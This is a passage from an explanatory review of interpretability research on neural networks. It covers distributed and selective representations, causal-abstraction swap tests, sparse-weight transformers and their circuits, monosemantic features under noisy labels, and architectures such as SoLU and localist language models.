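| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Neither unit is selective for x. When A is 2 or −2, we know x, but half the time A is 0 and x is completely uncertain, so A carries half a bit about x. A also carries half a bit about y, and the same is true of B. Yet half the sum of the two units equals x, and half their difference equals y.

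Fixing A at zero would damage the information about x and y equally. Removing the direction A + B, by subtracting ½(A + B) from both units, changes their activations to y and −y, which destroys all the information about x and leaves y intact. The information about x is therefore spread over the units but concentrated in one direction. This is why Leavitt and Morcos also searched for selective directions in their penalised networks. In superposition, the separation is less clean because the directions overlap.

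The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attention heads and whole layers, like individual units, are not natural divisions of what a network represents. An attention head can respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend over several layers.

### Fillers and roles

The idea that one system can be local in one description and distributed in another goes back to the connectionists of the 1980s. Hinton and colleagues described systems that are local at a large scale because they have separate modules, each of which uses a distributed code inside. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Paul Smolensky proposed in 1986 that a distributed code can become interpretable along directions that do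 not line up with units. In 1988 he argued that symbols and rules give an approximate, higher-level description of a system whose exact description is at the level of units.

Smolensky also worked out how a distributed pattern could store a symbolic structure such as a sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, apply this scheme to current language models. It divides a structure into fillers, which are the contents, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the number 2 fills the role "first". If a network simply added up one vector for each number, it could not distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. In the filler-role scheme, the layer's activity is instead

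h = f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third

where f and r are the vectors for fillers and roles, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. To recover the first number, a readout multiplies h by a vector u whose product with r_first is 1 and whose product with the other role vectors is 0. Only f₂ remains.

The two-unit example is the simplest case of this scheme. The fillers are the single numbers x and y, and their role vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The sum is (x + y, x − y), and u = (½, ½) recovers x.

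Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They fitted the filler-role formula, followed by a linear transformation, to the networks' activations. When they replaced the real activations with those from the formula, the networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time on average. They also used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in models that turn a text into a single vector, and over 60% in three language models with 8 to 20 billion weights. It also predicted almost exactly what happened when they copied activations from one sentence to another.

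A good fit shows that the contributions of the three words roughly add up, but not that the network reuses fillers. In the copying experiments, each filler vector had 128 numbers and the sentences contained only 82 different nouns and verbs, so the formula can give each pair of word and role any direction. It could fit just as well if "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object had nothing in common. A stricter test is to predict pairs that were absent when the formula was fitted. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory test of this kind, and the formula did extend to the missing pairs.

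*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025) proposes a different pair of codes that share the same units, one for which features are present and one for how they combine. In a language model with 3 billion weights, a standard decomposition into features left some activity unexplained. Adding a component for combinations reduced this error by 23%, but 95.5% of the improvement came from the component's linear part, so the result is only weak evidence for a separate code for combinations.

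### Testing a variable by swapping it

A readout can recover x from a layer even if the rest of the network does not use x. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether the network uses it. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and matches each of its variables to a subspace (the space spanned by one or more directions in a layer). They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both produce the same output.

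Researchers usually run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replace the subspace's value for the base with its value for the source. They leave the rest of the layer unchanged and let the network complete its computation.

Suppose x and y are both 1 in the base and both −1 in the source. In the two-unit example, the activations (A, B) are (2, 0) in the base and (−2, 0) in the source. Copying unit A from the source gives (−2, 0), which changes y as well as x. Copying the value along the direction ½(A + B) instead gives (0, −2), the pattern for x = −1 and y = 1, so only x changes.

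Researchers score a match by the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that every swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that locating a variable requires both this agreement and an explicit assignment of each variable to a part of the network.

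### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, a method for finding suitable subspaces automatically. It rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

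The paper shows why the rotation matters using a network that should output yes only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs yes if their activations add up to more than 1.8. The activations are 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs 1 and 1, and −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs 0 and 1. If the first unit represented the first input, copying its 0.60 into the second case should change the answer to yes, but 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. The swap works after rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, which recovers the original inputs.

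In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task from psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. A natural algorithm first works out whether the objects in each pair are identical, then compares the two results. The objects were random vectors, and the trained network also succeeded with vectors it had never seen. Geiger and colleagues then searched its first layer for the two intermediate results.

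| Parts of the first layer matched to the two results | Swaps with the predicted output |
|---|---|
| Best groups of neighbouring units | 60% |
| Units closest to the learned directions | 73% |
| One learned direction for each result | 88% |
| Two learned directions for each result | 97% |
| Eight learned directions for each result | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scores for learned directions come from a layer with 16 units, so the perfect match divided the whole layer between the two results. The information was more concentrated in directions than in units, but it did not fit into a single direction for each result. The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers measured them on the same swaps they used to find the directions.

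A subspace could pass this test by storing the two objects of a pair and leaving later layers to compare them. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues took the subspace for the first pair and searched inside it for a smaller subspace that held the first object. The best they found scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The network had apparently represented sameness separately from the objects.

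The same check had the opposite outcome in BERT, a language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But part of this subspace behaved as a record of a single word, with scores of 97% to 98%, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later extended the method to the language model Alpaca, with a version that learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

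### Causal emergence

Swapping tests whether a subspace matches a variable that a researcher has chosen in advance. Rajpal and Goodman instead measured whether a summary of a network's activity predicts its own future better than the separate units do. The measure, known as causal emergence, is

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the summary at time t, Yᵢ,ₜ is the activation of unit i at time t, and I is mutual information. The table shows Ψ for a summary that carries 1 bit of information about its next state.

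| How the units carry the bit | Sum over units | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| One unit carries all of it | 1 bit | 0 |
| Units A and B carry it as x | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ten units carry identical copies | 10 bits | −9 |
| Two units are in the same state for one value and in different states for the other | 0 bits | 1 |

Ψ is positive only when combinations of units carry information that the units lack separately. Redundant units lower it, because the sum counts the same information once for every unit that carries it. Ψ therefore does not measure how widely information is spread. It is often negative in large networks, so Rajpal and Goodman compared its values instead of relying on its sign.

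The recurrent part of their network was a reservoir of 500 units with fixed random weights. A trainable bottleneck layer compressed the reservoir's activity, and a linear readout predicted the next step of a series from the result. Each series came from a system of three variables, which the researchers projected randomly into ten dimensions with added noise. They trained on three systems (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B) and held out three others (Chen, Sprott A and Lissajous).

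The network failed even on new projections of the three training systems when it had no bottleneck. With the bottleneck, its errors on those projections and on the held-out systems were similar. Errors were lowest when the bottleneck had ten units, the same as the number of input dimensions, although the activity in those units remained roughly three-dimensional.

The researchers calculated Ψ using the three main directions of activity in the bottleneck as the summary. The prediction error fell steadily during training, but Ψ first fell and then rose to its maximum. They interpret the turning point as a shift from memorising to generalising. Training changed which combinations of reservoir units the bottleneck used. It did not change the reservoir's weights, so the rise in Ψ does not mean that the reservoir's units became less selective.

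Across the trained networks, errors were lower when the summary predicted its own future well. When two summaries were equally predictive, errors tended to be higher if the single units also carried much of the information. But the researchers did not vary Ψ on its own, and they leave open whether generalisation requires emergence. The evidence for the bottleneck is stronger because they compared networks with and without one.

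They also analysed recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. For each session, they trained a small network with a bottleneck to predict a rat's position and velocity from neurons in the hippocampus or the medial prefrontal cortex. In both regions, Ψ fell and later rose, reaching its minimum before the prediction error did. The analysis did not include a new maze, so it links this pattern to learning but not to generalisation.

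### Marr's three levels

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that researchers organise such findings using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced. Vilas and colleagues made a similar proposal in the same year. The levels are:

- the computational level, which is about what problem the system solves
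- the algorithmic level, which is about how it represents information and what steps it follows
- the implementation level, which is about which physical parts carry out those steps

He and colleagues use a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry a one if their sum is ten or more. At the implementation level, it may use gears or electronic circuits.

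In these terms, class selectivity is a measurement at the implementation level, while generalisation concerns the problem that the network solves. Morcos and colleagues, and Leavitt and Morcos, related the two without identifying the algorithm in between. The same algorithm can run on selective units or on mixtures like A and B, which may be one reason the relationship between selectivity and generalisation varies from network to network. He and colleagues think that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation.

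They argue that findings at one level limit what is possible at the others. Knowing what a network computes, or what its parts are, narrows down the algorithms it might use but can still leave many possibilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Marr's framework can show that an account of the algorithm is missing, but finding the right one still requires experiments such as swaps.

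### Can a flexible mapping find anything?

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object could count as running almost any program if there are no limits on how its physical states correspond to the program's states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for causal abstraction. They showed that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly matched to any network that solves the task, if the mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function.

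The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable and that different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer. Every output must also be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks usually come close to meeting these conditions.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. If each input produces a unique pattern in a layer, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input, look up the variable's value, and choose activations that lead to the desired output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

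In practice, flexible mappings can find a match even when the network cannot perform the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues got a match score above 80% from an untrained network. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The variable was the order of the names. With a nonlinear mapping, the match was nearly perfect in models with random weights.

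Restricting the mapping to rotations avoids much of this problem. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The score for rotations roughly followed the model's performance. Geiger and colleagues had also tried rotations on untrained networks. The rotations failed when the layers were small, but their scores rose when a layer had far more units than the input had numbers. Even rotations can therefore exploit random structure in a very wide layer.

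Restricting the mapping to rotations could also miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form, as some small recurrent networks do. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a more flexible mapping could capture this information but may also produce a variable that isn't in the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that implementation is always relative to a set of permitted mappings. Which mappings researchers should permit depends on the purpose of the explanation, and Geiger et al. particularly stress generalisation and prediction. For the network that compared pairs of objects, the mapping needed only a rotation.

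Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation is important. Their flexible mappings worked on new test sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem.

### Variables that a network does not use

Linear mappings can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with an extra unit, g, that has no outgoing connections and signals the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another unit, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. For a sentence about one man, g and n are both −1, and for a sentence about one woman, g is 1 and n is −1.

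These activations can also be described by g and n − g, because the conversion is linear and reversible. In the man's sentence, n − g is 0. If a researcher copies g = 1 from the woman's sentence and keeps n − g at 0, n becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although g normally has no effect.

The researchers found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum to the first should change the first answer to 81. They did not find such a variable using rotations alone, but they did find one using a slightly more flexible mapping that could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

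But removing these two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer. The mapping had apparently linked two directions that the model does not normally connect. The ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not normally rely on these dimensions, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

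Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that part of a network represents something only if the part contains information about it, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it. The supposed carry variable satisfies the first condition but probably not the second. A successful swap shows that a subspace can control the output, but not that it normally does.

Researchers disagree about how to recognise such cases. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a swap can succeed by linking a direction that later layers ignore to one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also extend partly into directions that later layers ignore, so a swap's use of those directions does not by itself make the result false. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the related problem that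 swaps can produce activations outside a network's normal range.

### Explaining generalisation or redescribing the network

Describing a layer by its directions instead of its units does not by itself explain how well the layer generalises. Like the linear mixtures of colour and shape discussed earlier, x + y and x − y are a rotated and enlarged copy of a code with separate units for x and y, so a linear readout can generalise equally well from either code. Generalisation can differ only if something affects the units differently from other directions, such as a later activation function, dropout or the loss of a unit.

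The experiment with pairs of objects helps to explain why the network succeeded with new objects. If the first layer represents sameness separately from the objects, the later layers do not need to have been trained on those objects. The match in BERT is equally perfect, but it offers no such explanation, because storing two words gives no reason to expect the right answer for a new pair.

The filler-role account could explain generalisation to new combinations. If "chef" has the same filler vector as a subject and as an object, what a model learns about chefs in one role can carry over to the other. The evidence for this is the exploratory test with missing pairs, while the close fits to familiar pairs mainly redescribe the activations. Rajpal and Goodman's bottleneck helps explain why their network could predict unfamiliar systems, but so far Ψ has only been shown to accompany that success.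 Marr's levels provide no basis for predicting how a particular network will generalise.

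## Can a network be built from selective parts and keep its accuracy?

The methods described so far look for interpretable variables in a trained network. Researchers can instead train a network to develop interpretable parts. Leavitt and Morcos tried the most direct version, rewarding class selectivity, which lowered accuracy. Other designs impose different limits, for example on the number of connections, the number of active units or the stretch of text the network attends to.

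### Transformers with very few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is non-zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and each number is a channel. A unit with only a few connections can read from or write to only a few channels. Spreading a feature over many channels or units therefore uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere. The design concentrates the computation in a small fraction of the weights, and any selectivity of the units is a by-product.

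The OpenAI researchers trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still received updates, so it could return if it grew larger than one of the weights that had been kept. All the weights were in use at first, and the number allowed to be non-zero fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. A unit that could read from 2,048 channels would then have about two non-zero input weights, so the researchers set a minimum of four to make units less likely to become permanently inactive.

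They also let only a quarter of the activations at each point be non-zero. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much made the models worse without making them easier to understand. One part of the models stayed dense, a table that adjusted the predictions based on the most recent token, so that the sparse weights did not have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Finding the smallest circuit

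To test whether these models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as units and the channels they read from or write to, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between nodes.

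The search gives every node an adjustable number. A node works as usual if its number is positive and stays fixed at its average activation if the number is negative. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. Switching a node on or off is abrupt and gives no useful gradient, so the researchers calculated the gradient as if the change were smooth. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the correct answer.

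The circuits in a sparse model had, on average, about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early unit responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them.

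Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

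Interpreting each circuit by hand took the researchers about a day, and they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. Many circuits, especially those for harder tasks, still contained units that responded to more than one thing.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues measured capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by circuit size. When they set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, the circuits got smaller but the loss got worse. When they made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both improved. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible positions for a weight, so the same number of weights can be placed better, and each unit has half as many connections on average.

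A sparse model can therefore match a dense one in accuracy, but Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both in training and in use. This is partly due to hardware. On the H100 chip, the components that multiply dense blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the more flexible components that suit scattered weights can do about 60 trillion.

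The researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models, but they hope to match the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. One of them writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they accept the downside of having to train a new model because the resulting circuits are so clean.

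Two other approaches avoid this drawback by working with ordinary models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the weights of a trained model as products of sparse matrices. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the units of ordinary language models already give as sparse a description as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

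### Do small circuits describe the whole model?

A small circuit is useful only if it works the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this in sparse models trained on simple English stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense one, mostly held up. It held on two pronoun tasks, but on a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

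Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10 nodes. The model had never learned this nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

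Circuits could also generalise differently from the model. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can solve these by using the first name, or by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On new sentences about two men or two women, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the circuits from 77 successful searches almost always failed on these sentences.

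Normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size between layers, may be part of the problem. Removing most of the nodes reduces the total activity, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have an effect that normally requires many. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, but they did not consistently generalise better.

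Drori blames the search method rather than the sparse training. The sparse and dense models went through the same kind of search, so the difference between them is probably real, but a stricter method could change the sixteenfold figure.

Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, removed 70% or 90% of its weights and trained it further to recover. Zhang then searched for circuits, sets of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about one class, while preventing normalisation from amplifying the remaining activity. In the original model, the average circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 nodes. Circuits in the main group of pruned models were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger.

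The weights did become more modular. Zhang measured how much more cleanly they split into groups than shuffled weights do. This score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. A network's weights can therefore become more modular without the network using fewer units for each decision. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original with 70% of the weights removed, but fell by about 20 points with 90% removed.

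This result does not contradict that of Gao and colleagues, because the networks differed. Zhang's model learned its computations while dense and kept at least a tenth of its weights, whereas the language models became sparse during training and kept as few as a thousandth. Zhang's model also recognised images, and recognising an alligator may take more units than closing a string. The experiments do not show which of these differences explains the results.

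### Can people understand a single weight?

Circuits explain what weights do in a chosen task, but those weights may do something else in other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across all the text a model handles.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

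recovery = (L_removed − L_rule) / (L_removed − L_intact)

Here L_intact is the model's normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. The inverse is the result of the reverse test, in which the weight works only where the rule does not apply. The rule's score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.00036 of this, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the text. In the strictest test, the average score also had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

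| Model | Share of weights that are non-zero | Interpretable share of the non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | about 1% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | about 2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 100% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 100% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. For every 10,000 possible weights, the sparse model has about 200, of which about 19 are interpretable. The dense model has all 10,000, of which about 150 are interpretable. Sparse training therefore produces fewer interpretable weights in total, but it has the advantage of leaving only about 180 weights to explain, compared with about 9,850 in the dense model.

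Weights can also be more specialised than the unit they feed. One unit in the model for Python code seemed to detect numbers, but its nine input weights had different rules, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meanings, so the test may have missed some interpretable weights. The test also shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes. All four models are very small by current standards, and the sparse ones have only tens of thousands of non-zero weights.

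### Monosemantic features and noisy data

Sparse weights made models easier to understand but did not improve their predictions. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direct benefit from more monosemantic features by comparing them with ordinary features on difficult data. They trained ResNet18 without labels using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and different images differently.

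Two methods made the features more monosemantic. One applies a sparse autoencoder to the trained network. The other trains the network with a version of contrastive learning in which activations cannot be negative. If negative values are allowed, two images can share many active units and still have a similarity of zero, because positive and negative contributions cancel. If they are not allowed, the similarity is zero only when no unit is active for both images, so unrelated images tend to activate different units. Both methods concentrate information in individual units, but only in the final representation.

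The researchers froze each representation and trained a linear classifier on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new images from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Condition | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 60% of training labels wrong | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
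| Strong random noise in test images | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Sketches as test images | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |

A classifier can learn something even when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label is 11 times as common as any particular wrong one when the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes.

Non-negative training helped most with wrong labels, much less with unusual test images, and not at all on clean data. On CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, it lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 52.8%.

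Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network, with and without a rule that the final activations could not be negative. With 10% of the training images, the rule raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9% but lowered accuracy on the training images from 88.5% to 83.6%. With all of them, it raised accuracy on new images by only half a point. This suggests that the rule limits how closely the network can fit its training data. A stronger penalty on the weights of an ordinary classifier might have a similar effect, so the gains do not necessarily come from monosemanticity itself.

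The features were also far from perfectly monosemantic. For each unit, the researchers took the images that activated it and measured the share belonging to the most common class. This share averaged 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% with the sparse autoencoder and 12.3% with non-negative training. With 100 equally common classes, a unit that every image activates scores 1%, so the measure partly reflects how many images activate a unit.

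### Why selectivity can both help and hurt

These results are compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that rewarding class selectivity lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues also found no gain on clean images, and they did not reward selectivity for the classes, since the first stage of their training used no labels. They changed only the final representation, while Leavitt and Morcos usually rewarded selectivity in every convolutional layer.

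Findings conflict more for distorted images. Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks were usually more robust to blur and noise, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a modest advantage for more monosemantic features. The results may differ because the studies examined different layers, but no experiment has varied selectivity in both the early layers and the final representation of the same network.

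Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a toy model of superposition with 40 features and 20 units. On clean data, the version that stored more than 20 features identified the strongest feature more accurately (58% against 50%). With 90% of the labels wrong, the version that stored only 20 features was more accurate (31% against 26%).

They also give a proof for two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single unit. The class depends on which feature is larger. A monosemantic unit outputs x₁ and a polysemantic one outputs x₁ − x₂. Their measure of how well a unit separates the classes is

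J = |μ₀ − μ₁| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the unit's average outputs for the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations. J favours the polysemantic unit on clean data and the monosemantic one when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

However, J depends on the scale of the output. Doubling every output halves J, although a linear classifier can separate the classes just as well as before. Fisher's criterion, which divides the squared distance between the averages by the sum of the variances, does not depend on scale. By that criterion, x₁ − x₂ remains the better output at every noise rate below 50%, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

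The largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested was Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned one version with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and another with a sparse form of LoRA. After training to classify film reviews, the sparse version was more accurate than the standard one (94.8% against 92.8%) and had a lower average score for harmful answers (3.5 against 7.9). When the models were trained to follow instructions, their harm scores were almost equal, at 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers measured how many activations were zero, but not whether units responded to a single feature, so the link to monosemanticity is indirect.

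### Discouraging monosemantic units

Wang, Di and colleagues proposed the opposite in 2023. Their method, described earlier, discourages activations far from a unit's usual level, and they also reported better results.

The two findings need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, which was how often the images that activate a unit share a class. A unit that is moderately active for every picture of a cat and inactive otherwise would score well on this measure without producing extreme activations, especially if cats were common. BERT, the language model in Wang and colleagues' tests, has at most a few hundred million weights, so its results are weak evidence about whether inhibiting monosemantic units would help today's largest models.

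### Competition between units

An activation function can also encourage features to have their own units. The Softmax Linear Unit, or SoLU, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes the units in a layer compete. It multiplies each unit's input by that input's share of the total after exponentiation:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

In a layer of four units, inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give outputs of 3.79, 0, 0 and 0, so the single strong signal is almost unchanged. Inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give outputs of only 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0. A network that spreads a feature over several units therefore gets a weaker signal.

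According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary, SoLU increased the share of interpretable units without making language models worse. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the superposition had only become harder to see. Many units still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which a later normalisation step could amplify.

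Layer normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, it turns 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0 into 1, 1, −1 and −1, exactly what it would have produced from the original inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the competition has no lasting effect on this pattern. SoLU may therefore lose little accuracy partly because so much superposition remained. This hidden mixing is SoLU's main limitation, while Barez and colleagues list unstable training and the difficulty of scaling up as limitations of sparse weights.

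Some methods make attention sparse, so that each attention head draws on only a few earlier tokens. Draye and colleagues did this in 2026 by fine-tuning a trained language model, and its performance stayed close to the original model's. Information then moves between tokens along fewer connections, but the features inside each token's representation can remain mixed.

### Specialised experts and separate inputs

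In a mixture of experts, a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Many large language models use this design because it saves computing power. The router selects whole experts, but nearly all the weights inside an expert are non-zero, so its units can mix features as much as those of any other network. Training the router to improve predictions also does not guarantee that each expert will cover a subject people would recognise.

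Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights. If each token uses only some of the experts, a model might be able to have more non-zero weights without relying on superposition. This could also reduce the computation needed for sparse training. They did not test the combination. Models of current size already use mixtures of experts to save computation, but this has not been proven to make their units selective.

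A much stricter design gives each input variable its own part of the model:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function f can be a small neural network, and a person can plot it to see exactly how its variable affects the output. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that such additive models can compete with ordinary neural networks on small tables of data. But they cannot represent interactions between variables unless the designer adds terms for them, and the number of possible terms grows rapidly with the number of variables. Without such a term, the model cannot compute the XOR of colour and shape in the earlier example. Additive models are therefore poorly suited to images and text, where the meaning of one pixel or word depends on many others.

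### Adjustable localist language models

Joachim Diederich has proposed language models with a "locality dial", a setting that moves a model between localist and distributed processing. The dial divides the text into blocks and penalises weights that let a token in one block attend to another block. A high setting should make it easy to see which part of the text the model is using.

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, gives a theorem about when attention will stay within the right block. A token's attention to each position is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is a score for how well the position matches and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply attention focuses. Suppose the best match in the right block always scores at least δ higher than any position in the other blocks. In a text of N positions, the share of attention that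 goes to the wrong blocks is then at most

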